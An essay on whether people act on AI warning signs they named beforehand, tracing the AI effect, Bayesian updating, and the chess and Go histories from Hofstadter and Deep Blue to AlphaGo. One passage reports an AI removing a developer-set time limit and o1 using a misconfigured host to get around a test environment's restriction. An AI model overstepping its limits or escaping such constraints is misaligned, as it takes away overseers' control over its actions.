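# Do People and Institutions Act on the AI Warning Signs They Named in Advance?

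## What counts as a warning sign, and what counts as acting on it

Since the 1950s, people have argued about whether machines could match the human mind and whether that should worry anyone. Many have named in advance a feat that would change their minds. In a recent comment thread on the blog Astral Codex Ten, for example, readers were discussing how far language models are from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work. One reader wrote, "I will throw in the towel when an AI administers this comment section." Another replied that OpenAI's GPT-5, with some extra training, could probably already do the job and match the blog owner's decisions on more than 95% of a random sample. That reader offered to build the moderator.

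A *conditional claim* is a statement made in advance of the form "if machines can do X, then Y follows". The *trigger* is X, the event or capability that should change a belief or start an action. The *promised response* is Y, that change or action. In the comment thread, the trigger is an AI moderator, and the promised response is throwing in the towel, presumably by giving up the view that AGI is far off. The trigger is vague because it could mean agreeing with a sample of past moderation decisions, or the harder task of running the comment section every day while people try to get around the moderator. The promised response is also vague, and no outsider can check whether someone has carried it out.

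Such vagueness is common. For *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Luke Muehlhauser of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy looked for old forecasts to score and found many that nobody could score. One from 1964 was that "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" would exist by 2000. It is unclear whether a program that does well on IQ tests but can do nothing else would count. "AGI" is hardly clearer as a trigger. In September 2026 Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker NVIDIA, and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, both said that AGI had arrived or was arriving with the model GPT-6 Astra. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) pointed out that neither had named a definition, a test or a threshold. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) proposes that independent, competent evaluators must be able to settle whether a system meets a definition of AGI, and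 that parties with a stake in the verdict must not be able to capture it. The same standard would work for triggers generally.

### Three claims that sound alike

"X requires general intelligence" is a claim about a task. Early AI researchers believed something like it about chess. Muehlhauser (2016), in a study of past AI forecasts, quotes a recollection that the young scientists of the 1950s and 1960s thought whoever understood the essence of great chess playing would have reached "the core of human intellectual behavior". If a machine then plays great chess, either it has general intelligence or the claim about chess was wrong. We can't tell which from the claim alone, and people can make such a claim without committing to do anything if a machine succeeds at the task.

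"X is decades away" is a forecast. If X comes early, the forecaster was wrong and has some reason to shorten other estimates made the same way. But you can expect a laundry-folding robot to be thirty years off without thinking its arrival would be a warning sign.

Statements such as "when X happens I will worry" and "when X happens we will stop" are promises about the speaker's own conduct. The most formal version is the *if-then commitment*, a pledge or rule to apply specified safeguards, or to pause, if an AI model reaches a specified capability. The *capability threshold* is the level of dangerous ability that triggers the commitment, and the *safeguards* are the required security measures and protections against misuse.

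*The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) sorts predictions about AI into timelines, scenarios (if this happens, the world will change in that way), plans (if someone tries this, it will work) and a mixed group of general statements about the field, including claims that something is impossible. "X is decades away" is a timeline, and "X requires general intelligence" fits in the mixed group. A promise to worry or act has no natural place in the scheme because it isn't a prediction about AI. Only the speaker can make it false, by failing to keep it, whatever is discovered about machines.

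Most of the historical record consists of claims about tasks and forecasts about dates. Scott Alexander's 2024 Astral Codex Ten essay *Sakana, Strawberry, and Scary AI* lists familiar tasks that people offered as marks of real intelligence, including holding a conversation, winning at chess, working out what a pronoun refers to, writing poetry, and finding new proofs. Each time a machine managed one, people declined to call it intelligent. That history bears only indirectly on whether people keep promises to act. A promise can have a named owner and a deadline, which should make it harder to abandon than an opinion about chess. But pausing a product is expensive and changing an opinion costs nothing, so the record on opinions could just as easily make people seem more likely to keep their promises than they are.

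In 2010, Alexander writes, people would have called an AI dangerous if it lied to users to achieve its goals, did things its makers neither programmed nor wanted, edited its own code to gain power, or hacked its way out of a test environment. By 2024 he could point to a case of each. An "AI scientist" from the Japanese startup Sakana removed a time limit that its developers had set. OpenAI's model o1 had to read a protected file that testers had accidentally made unreachable, so it used a misconfigured part of the host computer to start a new environment with the file inside. Both cases seem mundane once explained. Sakana's coding tool, for example, fixes the errors reported to it, and running out of time is an error. Alexander worries that "nothing will ever seem scary after a real AI does it", though he grants that dismissing each case may be correct. But he attributes these signs to people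 in general, with no named speaker or stated response, so no one had made a promise that could be broken.

### What can happen once a machine meets the trigger

There are five outcomes worth keeping apart:

1. *Honoured*: the machine meets the trigger and the promised response follows.
2. *Dropped openly with a reason*: the speaker announces that the trigger no longer counts, and explains why.
3. *Redefined*: the speaker keeps the claim but changes X, so that the machine's feat falls short of it.
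4. *Disputed*: the speaker, or somebody else, denies that the machine has really done X.
5. *Forgotten*: nobody brings the claim up again, the speaker included.

People can sometimes disagree in good faith about whether a warning sign has appeared. On ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark in which an AI must work out the rules and goals of unfamiliar interactive environments, the AGI Society reports two scores for GPT-6 Astra: 62.7% with the standard test software, and 99.9% with an adapter that preserves the model's reasoning from one request to the next. Someone who had promised to change their mind at 90% could reasonably argue that the threshold had or had not been met. But a dispute can also be a convenient excuse for not changing one's mind. Tetlock (1998), in *Close-call counterfactuals and belief-system defenses*, found that experts whose conditional forecasts had failed tended to think that the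 predicted outcome had nearly happened, so they had been almost right. The experts with the strongest preference for closure and simplicity did this most.

### The "AI effect"

AI researchers have complained for half a century that their critics stop counting a task as a sign of intelligence once a machine can do it, a tendency known as the *AI effect*. The attributions of the best-known wordings of this complaint are doubtful. *Quote* (2024), a dated list by the quotation researcher Garson O'Toole, starts in 1971, when Donald Michie credited Bertram Raphael with calling AI a collective name for problems that we do not yet know how to solve properly by computer. In 1979 Pamela McCorduck, a historian of the field, described "a chorus of critics" who answered every new achievement by saying that it wasn't thinking. In the same year Douglas Hofstadter credited the computer scientist Larry Tesler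 with "AI is whatever hasn't been done yet". Tesler corrected this in *CV*, a page on his own website, writing that around 1970 he had said "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet" and that other people later called the phenomenon the AI effect. Books regularly credit "As soon as it works, no one calls it AI anymore" to the AI pioneer John McCarthy, but O'Toole found no attribution to him before October 2011, after his death.

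Tesler's correction matters because his wording is about what people take intelligence to be, while the one Hofstadter printed is about what gets called AI. O'Toole notes that programs for symbolic algebra counted as AI until they worked well, and then became part of the study of algorithms. But nobody goes back on a conditional claim by renaming a research field. Tesler thought people redefined intelligence out of pride, because many of them define humanity by its supposedly unique intelligence and so conclude that whatever a machine or an animal can do must be something else.

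### How far a met trigger should move a belief

Whether the critics were being unfair depends on how much the feat should have moved them. Bayes' rule is the standard way to work this out. In words, your belief after seeing some evidence depends on your belief beforehand and on how much likelier the evidence is if the belief is true than if it is false. In symbols, with $H$ for "general AI is near" and $W$ for "a computer beats the world chess champion":

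$$P(H\mid W)=\frac{P(W\mid H)\,P(H)}{P(W\mid H)\,P(H)+P(W\mid \neg H)\,P(\neg H)}$$

Suppose you give general AI a 10% chance of being near. You think a chess win is 90% likely if it is near and 5% likely if it isn't. Then a computer wins:

$$P(H\mid W)=\frac{0.9\times 0.1}{0.9\times 0.1+0.05\times 0.9}=\frac{0.09}{0.135}\approx 67\%$$

Now you learn that the machine won by searching enormous numbers of positions on special-purpose hardware, as IBM's Deep Blue did in 1997. If you had known that this would be enough, you would have called a win 60% likely even with general AI still far off. Replacing 0.05 with 0.6 gives 0.09/0.63, or about 14%. The win is now only 1.5 times as likely under one hypothesis as under the other, down from 18 times in the first calculation.

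A sign that turns out to be weak loses most of its force, but it doesn't become evidence for the other side, because fourteen per cent is still more than ten. *Reframing the "AI Effect"* overlooks this. Bailey reasonably argues that narrow programs turned out to be capable of tasks people thought would need human-level AI, but then concludes that we can stop worrying about a superintelligence taking over. The chess result doesn't support that conclusion.

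The calculation also shows how you could evade the warning. If you raise the 5% to 90% after the event, your belief returns to exactly 10%, where it was before the chess was played. The arithmetic is the same whether you raised the number because you learned something or because you disliked the answer.

### Why the first signs to fall are the weakest

In 2017 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned about advanced AI, gave a reason to expect honest revisions of this kind. People make errors, some of them large, when they guess how much thought a task needs. Machines master tasks in order of how hard they are for machines. So among the tasks that seem to need deep intelligence, the first that machines master will tend to be those whose difficulty people overestimated most. If a program did something impressive in 1974, the task probably had a simple solution, since AI in 1974 wasn't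 very good. Yudkowsky called this adverse selection. It is like an auction, where the winning bidder is usually the one who most overrated the goods.

Bailey's account of chess suggests where such large errors come from. People use many abilities at once to play chess, and they assumed there was no other way to play it well. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue more generally in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* that AI is likely to combine superhuman ability in some domains with subhuman ability in others, in patterns we don't see in people. Exams work because a person who can do something very hard can usually do easier, related things, but that inference doesn't hold for machines.

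Forecasting provides a little evidence too. An analysis published by Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) found that forecasters in a tournament on the prediction site Metaculus had underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated computing power, publication measures and, to a lesser extent, economic indicators. Adverse selection would produce roughly this pattern, with AI systems passing the tests before the wider changes that people associate with them occur. The same pattern would also appear if developers were aiming at benchmarks.

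The argument weakens as AI completes more of the tasks. The first of twenty signs to appear may well be the most overrated one, but that can't explain away eighteen of them. In the Astral Codex Ten essay, Alexander says he feels pulled both ways, because any single advance looks like a mere trick, but after many of them, refusing to count them looks like culpable goalpost-moving.

Yudkowsky concluded that every sign short of AGI will be open to argument, so none will work like a fire alarm. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, but everyone hears it and can then leave without looking foolish. He cited a 1968 experiment in which Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in questionnaires. Students who were alone responded 75% of the time, compared with 10% for students sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke. If he is right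 about why fire alarms work, a trigger that many people have agreed on beforehand could be worth having even when it is mediocre evidence, because it would let them act together without looking foolish.

### Telling a poor proxy from moved goalposts

A *poor proxy* is a trigger that machines turn out to reach without having what it was supposed to indicate. *Moving the goalposts* means replacing or redefining a trigger after a machine has met it, without a reason that people would have accepted beforehand. The two can look identical from outside because in both cases someone says afterward that meeting the trigger didn't count.

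People who discount a warning sign they named in advance may do so only because they want to keep their old view. Motives are hard to see, but one can check whether people with the opposite wish accept the same reason for discounting it. Yudkowsky thinks AGI could kill everyone and Bailey told readers to stop worrying about it, yet they agree that chess needed less intelligence than people had supposed. Their agreement makes it much more likely that the reason is based on facts about chess and not on a wish to keep the old view.

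One test of an objection raised after the machine's win is whether the speaker would have made it beforehand. If told the day before the match that the machine would win by brute search, many speakers would have said at once that such a win would prove little, so they can fairly say so afterward. The objection that the machine "doesn't really understand chess" fails the test because it applies to any machine playing any game, and a speaker who believed it should never have offered chess as a sign. A second test is how the speaker interpreted the years without a win. On the numbers above, a confirmed failure to beat the champion would have lowered belief in near-term general AI from 10% to about 1%. Someone who treated the machines' failures as evidence can't consistently dismiss the success.

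Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* includes a looser version of this test, in which a friend of the writer suggests that most people in 1995 would have called today's AI humanlike. They probably would have, but they would have been judging by performance alone, which is how people were misled about chess. The test should also give them the reason for changing the definition and the facts about how the machine works.

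One test is whether the speaker named a new sign and trusted their own signs less. The 2026 essay *Summits and Goalposts* applies the philosopher Imre Lakatos's distinction between research programmes that respond to trouble with new predictions and those that only explain it away. Astronomers who found Uranus off course proposed an unseen planet, calculated where it should be, and found Neptune. Defenders of an Earth-centred universe added epicycles to make their model fit what had already been observed. The essay compares the ARC-AGI benchmarks to the Neptune case, because each new version comes with a prediction of what current systems should find hard. This seems a fair description of the science, but it leaves out the promised response. A series of ever-better tests can be entirely honest and still never require anyone to act, because there is always another version coming.

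People skip the step of trusting their own signs less, though it makes a large difference. Suppose the speaker who came out of the chess match at 14% now names a new sign, again calling it 90% likely if general AI is near and 5% likely if not. If a machine meets it, their belief that general AI is near should rise to 75%. But this speaker has just been wrong about such a 5% figure by a factor of twelve. If they allow an even chance that the new 5% should also be 60%, they should use the average, 32.5%, and their belief rises only to about 32%. People who keep naming decisive signs and later finding that they weren't decisive have not made this adjustment.

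### The cases that people remember

The most famous early predictions about AI are a poor sample of what people said, and Muehlhauser, who went back to the sources, found that several had been much exaggerated in the retelling. Herbert Simon wrote in 1960 that machines would within twenty years be capable "of doing any work that a man can do", but in a passage arguing that people would keep a comparative advantage in many jobs. Marvin Minsky's supposed prediction of average human intelligence "in from three to eight years" comes from a 1970 article in *Life* that also gets Alan Turing's first name wrong, and Minsky vehemently denied having said it. A 1972 survey of 67 computer scientists gives a better idea of what the field expected: 27% predicted adult human-level intelligence within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% later than that.

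Even accurate quotations can mislead if they were selected because the experts were wrong. *Failures in technology forecasting*, a 2020 post by Michael Aird, examined the stories that Yudkowsky and the philosopher Toby Ord had told about experts who dismissed a technology shortly before it arrived. Wilbur Wright's remark in 1901 that men would not fly for fifty years rests on his own recollection in a speech of 1908. Enrico Fermi called a nuclear chain reaction a "remote possibility" and, when asked, said he meant ten per cent. Aird mainly argues that people looking for expert blunders would have found these four whether experts are right 99% of the time or 1% of the time, so finding them is little evidence of how reliable experts are. Critics in the comments answered that an expert who says "remote" and means ten per cent misleads the listener just as badly as one who is wrong. That's a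 good point about Fermi, but the four cases were still chosen because they looked like blunders.

The same bias affects stories about broken conditional claims. People are more likely to retell the story of a famous scientist who named a sign and then disowned it than that of someone who quietly changed their mind. In *The AI people have been right a lot*, Matthews writes about people who staked their careers on AI, which he thought was a bad bet at the time, and asks what he should learn from having been wrong. He hadn't named a sign in advance, so this isn't an honoured claim, but lists of moved goalposts leave out public revisions like his. They also leave out claims that everybody forgot, which would count as not honoured. Measuring how often people honour such claims would require collecting statements before anyone knew how they would turn out, and following up every one.

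## Chess: Hofstadter's prediction and Deep Blue

Chess is a better-documented case than most. Decades before a champion chess machine existed, several people published their views on what it would mean, and they lived to comment on it.

### Why researchers chose chess

In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, Shannon (1950) conceded that computer chess perhaps had no practical importance, but hoped that solving it would "act as a wedge" for more significant problems. Early researchers put their faith in chess for the same reason, expecting the principles behind great play to carry over to other tasks that need intelligence. Muehlhauser quotes a 1983 recollection of that faith, which includes the somewhat resigned remark that somebody might have noticed how many brilliant chess players are otherwise unexceptional.

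In a 1957 speech written with Allen Newell, Herbert Simon made four predictions for the next ten years. He said that a computer would become world chess champion, "unless the rules bar it from competition", that a computer would prove an important new theorem, that one would write music that critics found beautiful, and that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs or of qualitative statements. He also said that the world already contained "machines that think, that learn, and that create". Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints the speech at length.

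The ten years passed without a computer becoming champion. In 1968 David Levy, an International Master (the rank below grandmaster), bet that no computer would beat him within a decade, and the Computer History Museum's *Endgame* records that he won. The terms of the bet set the player and the deadline, so the outcome was unambiguous, but they didn't cover what a machine's win would mean. In 1984 a panel of experts still disagreed about whether a computer would ever beat the best human player.

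### "Programs of general intelligence"

In his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter predicted that no program that only played chess would be able to beat everyone at it. Programs that could beat anyone might come along, he wrote, but they would be "programs of general intelligence", and one of them might turn down a game because it was bored with chess and wanted to talk about poetry.

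Hofstadter's warning sign was a chess program that could beat anyone, which he predicted would have general intelligence. He did not promise to do anything if one appeared, and he called his answers personal opinions that might change as he learned more and as AI developed.

Hofstadter had two reasons for his prediction. The first was his theory that real intelligence needs the ability to "jump out of the system", meaning to step back from a task and look at it from outside. He thought a champion would need this ability, and that a program that had it could not be confined to chess. The second reason came from his friend Eliot Hearst, a psychologist and former captain of the US Olympic chess team. Hearst argued that experts see a configuration of pieces as a certain kind of position that calls for a certain kind of strategy, while programs search through possible continuations. He argued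 that programs would never reach the top without the experts' kind of perception.

Good evidence suggested that people get better at chess without searching more extensively. *Mind over Machine* (Hoekenga, 2007) describes how the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot asked players in 1938 to think aloud over positions from tournament games. The grandmasters examined no more possibilities than players just below them, but went straight to the best ones. Neil Charness later followed one player for nine years, from weak amateur to leading Canadian master, and found that the player analysed positions no more extensively at the end than at the start.

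But it didn't follow that a machine would have to play the way people do, and by 1979 there was already a hint that it wouldn't. McCarthy (1997), in *AI as Sport*, recalls that early programs picked out promising moves to explore, roughly as people do. Around 1969 programmers had the machine examine every move instead, and the programs improved because the old ones had sometimes thrown away good moves.

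### How Deep Blue chose its moves

IBM's Deep Blue combined search with evaluation. The search starts from the position on the board and generates the legal moves, the replies to each, the replies to those, and so on. At the end of each line an evaluation function $e$ turns the position into a number by weighing features of it. Deep Blue's 1997 version had more than 8,000 such features. The program then works backwards, assuming that it will always choose the highest number and its opponent the lowest. If $p_m$ is the position after move $m$, the value of position $p$ is

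$$V(p)=\begin{cases} e(p) & \text{at the end of the search}\\ \max_m V(p_m) & \text{if the machine is to move}\\ \min_m V(p_m) & \text{if the opponent is to move}\end{cases}$$

A shortcut called alpha-beta lets the program skip much of the search. Once the program finds one reply that makes a move worse than another it has already examined, it can ignore the other replies to that move without changing the result.

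The rest of Deep Blue's strength came from its hardware. *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips* (Hsu, 1999) reports that the machine had 30 processors and 480 special-purpose chips, and that each chip could handle 2 to 2.5 million positions a second. A general-purpose computer would have needed up to 40,000 instructions per position. During games, Deep Blue averaged about 200 million positions a second, or 36 billion in the three minutes available for a typical move.

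With about 40 legal moves at every turn, 36 billion positions would cover not quite seven turns ahead, counting both players' turns. Simon and the computer scientist Toshinori Munakata estimated in *The Implications of Kasparov Vs. Deep Blue* (1997), a two-part article with Seirawan, that alpha-beta and similar methods left only four or five moves to follow at each turn. On that estimate, 36 billion positions would reach at least fifteen turns ahead.

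This machinery was useless outside chess, and some of it was surprisingly limited even within chess. Davis points out in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach* that Deep Blue could not determine whether a bishop on a black square could ever move to a white one. Hearst was right about how people become top players, but Deep Blue reached that level by a method he thought would not work. In terms of the earlier Bayesian example, a win by this method was likely even if general AI was far off.

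Garry Kasparov, the world champion, lost one game to Deep Blue in Philadelphia in February 1996 but won the match 4–2. In the New York rematch in May 1997, he won the first game, resigned the second in a position he could have drawn, and drew the next three. He made a mistake in the opening of the sixth game and lost it in 19 moves, giving Deep Blue the match 3½–2½.

### Did Hofstadter move the goalposts?

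Hofstadter gave up his prediction before Deep Blue had won a match. *Deep Blue Still Stuck In Shallows*, a February 1996 New York Times report carried in The Spokesman-Review, quotes him as saying, "My God, I used to think chess required thought. Now, I realize it doesn't." He said a program could bypass deep thinking, the way you can fly without flapping your wings. In a later essay, he wrote that we had learned from Deep Blue that chess "is more mechanical than we had realized", much as we had learned this about arithmetic from earlier computers.

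When Hofstadter pointed to Deep Blue's narrowness, he was admitting an error, though some readers hear an excuse. He had claimed in 1979 that no machine that could only play chess would become champion. Deep Blue's win therefore meant either that it had general intelligence or that he had been wrong about chess, and Deep Blue plainly couldn't talk about poetry.

Hofstadter could also have argued for years that his condition had not been met. A program that "can beat anyone" must do more than win one match by a single point, and MIT Technology Review's *Higher Games* recalls that top players drew matches against later programs in 2002 and 2003. Instead, he openly dropped his claim about chess and gave a sound reason, that chess was a poor proxy for general intelligence.

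Hofstadter did overstate the lesson of Deep Blue's win. It shows that chess doesn't require general intelligence, but concluding that chess doesn't require thought takes a further argument. In *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?*, McDermott (1997) attacks the usual one, that the machine only searches "blindly". Any explanation of intelligence worth having must break it down into steps that are not themselves intelligent, and single neurons presumably show no insight either. If blind steps ruled out intelligence, neither a machine nor a brain could be intelligent. McDermott still denied that Deep Blue was intelligent, but because it couldn't recognise a chess piece or discuss the game it had just won, an objection that some future machine could meet.

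Between the two matches, Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, accepted that events had "thoroughly disproved" the prediction but thought Hofstadter "profoundly right" in a deeper sense. He argued that the book was really about the ability to move between a task and a higher-level view of it, which Kasparov had used to find the machine's weaknesses and win. He added that this point would stand even if a later program beat the best human.

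Davis counts Kasparov's 1996 victory in favour of the deeper point, though he wouldn't have counted a defeat against it. In 1997 Kasparov again relied on an "anticomputer" style meant to exploit the machine's lack of long-term strategy, and this time he lost. Davis had announced beforehand that a loss wouldn't change his mind, so he can't fairly be accused of changing his standard afterwards, but he also can't claim the 1996 match as proof.

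Language models challenge the deeper point more than chess did. In *LLMs and self-referentiality*, Aaronson (2026) argues that many readers of Hofstadter's book came away believing self-reference would be the secret of AI, and that they were wrong. Nobody had to build self-reference into today's systems, which learned to talk about themselves through the same training that lets them talk about plate tectonics. Aaronson grants that a defender could say the loop emerges during training, since the book never claimed engineers would have to build it in. I would keep Davis's modest claim that a reasoner who can abstract will do far more than one who can't, but that ability needed much less special design than readers of the book expected.

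### From Chopin to ChatGPT

Hofstadter's 1979 book named music as a sign as well as chess. He wrote that it would be a long time before programs composed music of any new beauty. He called the idea that a cheap music box might soon produce pieces worthy of Chopin or Bach "a grotesque and shameful misestimation of the depth of the human spirit". He later said he would have staked his life on this.

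In the spring of 1995 Hofstadter found a mazurka in the style of Chopin by EMI (Experiments in Musical Intelligence), a program by the composer David Cope. He played it on his piano and was "truly shaken". *Sounds Like Bach* explains that EMI chops a composer's works into fragments and reassembles them, keeping the local flow of each voice similar to the originals and putting fragments in places similar to those they came from. When Hofstadter tried the program on lecture audiences, about a third usually mistook imitation Bach for real Bach. At the Eastman School of Music, nearly all the composition and theory faculty took EMI's mazurka for Chopin's and Chopin's for the computer's. These were informal votes on a few short pieces, but the Eastman voters were the best placed to tell the difference.

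Hofstadter thought it would be "cowardly and dishonest" to call EMI trivial. He admitted that he would have paid it little attention if he had only read how it worked and not heard its music. He considered three gloomy explanations: that Chopin, music, or the human mind was shallower than he had thought. He had responded to computer chess by lowering his opinion of the game, but after EMI he left open the possibility that he had overrated the mind.

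When Hofstadter told the New York Times in February 1996 that it would be "a terrible thing" if a computer created music at an artistic level, EMI had already shaken him the year before. The timing is awkward for him, but he has a possible defence. In *The Surprising Prowess of an Automated Music Composer*, he says he could have believed the mazurka was by a graduate student who loved Chopin, but perhaps not by Chopin himself. He could therefore reasonably think that EMI had not yet met his condition, though the newspaper's readers had no way of knowing how close it had come.

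Hofstadter was also slow to lose confidence in his own signs. After computers mastered chess, he stood by his other speculations, and in the later essay on Deep Blue he still did not expect full human intelligence to emerge from anything with an architecture far simpler than the brain's. In January 2007 he said that progress was a little faster than he would have thought, but that a chess program had no intelligence at all.

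In other settings Hofstadter took the possibility more seriously. He organised symposia on superintelligent machines in 1999 and 2000. In 2014 he told a group of Google engineers that he was "terrified" and admitted that he had been "dead wrong" about chess. Melanie Mitchell, his former doctoral student, attended the meeting and describes it in her 2019 book, which also quotes a follow-up interview with him. By her account, the rapid improvement of chess programs had first made him doubt that human-level AI was remote. He was most frightened that the mind might turn out to be a "bag of tricks".

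Even so, *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on Deep Learning and AI* notes that Hofstadter energetically criticised the language models GPT-2 and GPT-3, and that people widely cited him as an authority against them. He publicly reversed his position in a 2023 podcast interview with Kim, *Doug Hofstadter*. He said he had expected human-level AI to take hundreds of years, but now thought machines might eclipse humanity in five years, or twenty. He listed Kasparov's defeat, Go programs, translation and poetry among the supposedly unreachable goals that machines had reached. He was astonished that deep thinking could come out of a network whose signals travel in only one direction, and he concluded that the human mind might be less complex than he had imagined.

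Hofstadter had not expected this simple architecture to produce intelligence, and he changed his mind when that later claim failed. But in the same month that his reversal drew wide attention, The Decoder's *Douglas Hofstadter thinks GPT-4 may undermine the nature of truth* (2023) reported his warning against treating the systems as reliable authorities. Whether a system thinks is a separate question from whether you should trust what it writes. Hofstadter revised his beliefs openly, but he took 26 years after Deep Blue to revise the most important one.

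### Kasparov, Simon and the commentators

Kasparov had made a bolder conditional claim than Hofstadter's. In 1989, after beating one of Deep Blue's predecessors, he said that a computer able to beat the world champion could also "write the best plays" and know everything about history, literature and people. He called this impossible. In a 1996 Time article, *The Day That I Sensed a New Kind of Intelligence*, he described a pawn sacrifice by Deep Blue as "a wonderful and extremely human move" and his first glimpse of artificial intelligence.

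A year later, humanlike play had the opposite effect on Kasparov. In the second game of the rematch, Deep Blue declined a pawn he had offered as bait, and he began to suspect that a person had intervened. Hoekenga reports no real evidence for this. IBM refused to give him the machine's logs during the match and supplied them the day after it ended, which did not satisfy him. He said it was time for Deep Blue "to play real chess". The result had shown that his 1989 claim was wrong, and he responded by disputing the result. His demand for "real chess" clearly moved the goalposts, because he had agreed to play the match he had just lost.

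Simon's record is more mixed. His forecast was off by thirty years. In 1996 he explained that he had expected machines to catch up by having a sense of where to look, and had not understood that brute force would be enough. He still said, "I would call what Deep Blue does thinking." After the 1997 match, he and Munakata argued that knowledge explained most of the machine's improvement. Because there are four or five moves to follow at each turn, doubling its speed lets it look only about half a turn further ahead, yet grandmasters saw a change in the quality of its play.

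Simon never withdrew credit from a machine once it succeeded, but he had been saying since 1957 that machines could think, so a chess win hardly tested that belief. He was less straightforward about the dates. In *citation needed for your prediction about chess* (Rapaport and Simon, 1998), he told a philosopher who had asked for the source of the forecast that his four predictions were "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and that he would make them again. By then computers had beaten the champion, proved a novel theorem and fooled music professors, so he could argue that he had been right about what machines would do. But he had to overlook the words "within ten years", which were in all four forecasts, to call them highly successful.

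McDermott handled a failed forecast better. After the 1996 match he had told his students that computers would need many years to challenge the best humans. He admitted the error in print within days of the 1997 result and called Deep Blue "a little bit" intelligent. The grandmaster Yasser Seirawan, in his half of the article with Simon and Munakata, admitted that he had expected Kasparov to win easily, but then described the human's eventual defeat as inevitable. Lanier wrote afterward in *Why the Deep Blues?* that the only suspense was how elegantly the programmers would win. The divided panel of 1984 suggests that the outcome looked less certain beforehand.

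The philosopher John Searle had never accepted chess as a sign of machine intelligence, so he did not have to change his standard when Deep Blue won. Before the 1997 match he called chess mathematically trivial, compared Deep Blue to a pocket calculator, and said that human intelligence requires consciousness. Gelernter wrote in *How Hard Is Chess*, with the rematch tied and one game left, that Deep Blue had no more of a mind than a flowerpot. He thought computers might one day imitate any human behaviour and still have no mind. Both men were consistent, but no performance by a machine could have changed their view.

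McCarthy criticised the victory and said what would impress him more. He compared computer chess to what genetics would have become if geneticists had concentrated on breeding fruit flies to race: "We would have some science, but mainly we would have very fast fruit flies." He wanted tournaments with severe limits on computation, so that programs would have to win with better ideas. He also pointed to Go, where a position can offer up to 361 moves and programs were still weak. People handle so many moves by dividing the board into regions and analysing them somewhat separately, and McCarthy thought a strong Go program would have to do the same.

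## Go: from "a hundred years" to AlphaGo

McCarthy was not the only critic of Deep Blue to name Go as a better test. The rules of Go are simple. Two players take turns placing black and white stones on the intersections of a 19-by-19 grid, each trying to enclose more territory than the other. A player captures a group of the opponent's stones by surrounding it.

### Why the chess method failed

A chess player has about 35 legal moves at each turn and a Go player about 200, according to The New York Times' *To Test a Powerful Computer, Play an Ancient Game* (1997). Looking four moves ahead means considering about 1.5 million possible lines of play in chess and 1.6 billion in Go. Looking fourteen moves ahead in Go leaves some ten thousand trillion possibilities even after a program discards most lines of play, and a computer as fast as Deep Blue would have needed a year and a half to choose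 one move.

Go positions are also hard to evaluate, so speed alone wouldn't have solved the problem. In chess, counting the pieces gives a rough idea of who is ahead, but in Go all the stones are alike, and a single stone can turn a losing position around. Expert players sense whether a group of stones is "alive" (the opponent can't capture it) or "dead" (nothing can save it). Programmers tried to code this knowledge by hand. The Many Faces of Go, a leading program by the engineer David Fotland, recognised some 1,100 patterns and used about 200 strategic ideas, such as "attack a weak group", to cut the 200 possible moves to five or ten. A good amateur could still beat it easily.

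### The forecasts

The same 1997 article quotes Piet Hut, an astrophysicist and Go fan at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, who said it might be "a hundred years before a computer beats humans at Go", or even longer. He argued that a reasonably intelligent beginner could beat every existing program after a few months. This was a fair description of the programs of 1997 but gave little idea of how fast they would improve. A Taiwanese foundation had offered $1.4 million for a program that could beat a human champion, and the offer expired in 2000.

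Programs began to improve quickly around 2006, when programmers found a way around the problem of judging positions. The method, Monte Carlo tree search, plays a position out to the end many times with partly random moves, counts how often each side wins, and spends more time on the moves that do well. Scientific American's *Silicon Smackdown* reported that a program using a new algorithm could take on strong human players. In August 2009 the program Fuego beat the Taiwanese master Chou Chun-hsun on a small 9-by-9 board. Fuego's developers wrote in IEEE Spectrum (2014) that it contained no knowledge of Go beyond the basic rules. So there was evidence years before AlphaGo that a machine could judge positions, at least on a small board, without a human expert's knowledge of patterns.

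Forecasts still put a win on the full board many years away. In 2014 Rémi Coulom, who wrote the strong program Crazy Stone, guessed that beating the best players might take another ten years, adding that he didn't like to make predictions. Engelking, in *Go, Go AlphaGo*, recalls that experts had considered even 2030 optimistic. Google's *AlphaGo* (2016) also cites a forecast of at least ten more years, though the company was announcing its own program and had an incentive to pick a pessimistic forecast. In 2007 Feng-hsiung Hsu, who designed Deep Blue's chips, predicted a champion Go machine within ten years. His date was much more accurate, but he expected the machine to win by brute force.

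### How AlphaGo works

AlphaGo, built by the Google-owned company DeepMind, combined Monte Carlo tree search with neural networks, which are programs that learn by adjusting millions of numbers to fit examples. DeepMind's 2016 paper in *Nature* describes the training. The developers first trained a "policy network" on about 30 million positions from the games of strong human players, until it could predict the player's next move 57% of the time. The network then played against earlier versions of itself, and the training made it more likely to choose moves that led to wins. The developers then used self-play games to train a second network, the "value network", to estimate who would win from a given position. This network served as the evaluation function that nobody had managed to write by hand.

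During a game, AlphaGo ran a long series of simulations from the current position. At each step of a simulation it followed the move $a$ with the highest value of

$$Q(a)+c\,P(a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1+N(a)}$$

Here $Q(a)$ is the average result of earlier simulations that tried the move, and $P(a)$ is the probability that the policy network gives it. $N(a)$ is the number of times the search has tried the move, $N$ is the total number of tries for all moves from that position, and the constant $c$ sets how much the search explores. At first the search mostly follows the policy network's probabilities. As it tries a move more often, the second term shrinks, and the move's average result matters more. Each simulation ended with a score that averaged the value network's estimate and the outcome of one quick playout. AlphaGo then played the move it had tried most often. When it beat the European champion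 Fan Hui 5–0 in October 2015, it evaluated thousands of times fewer positions than Deep Blue had against Kasparov.

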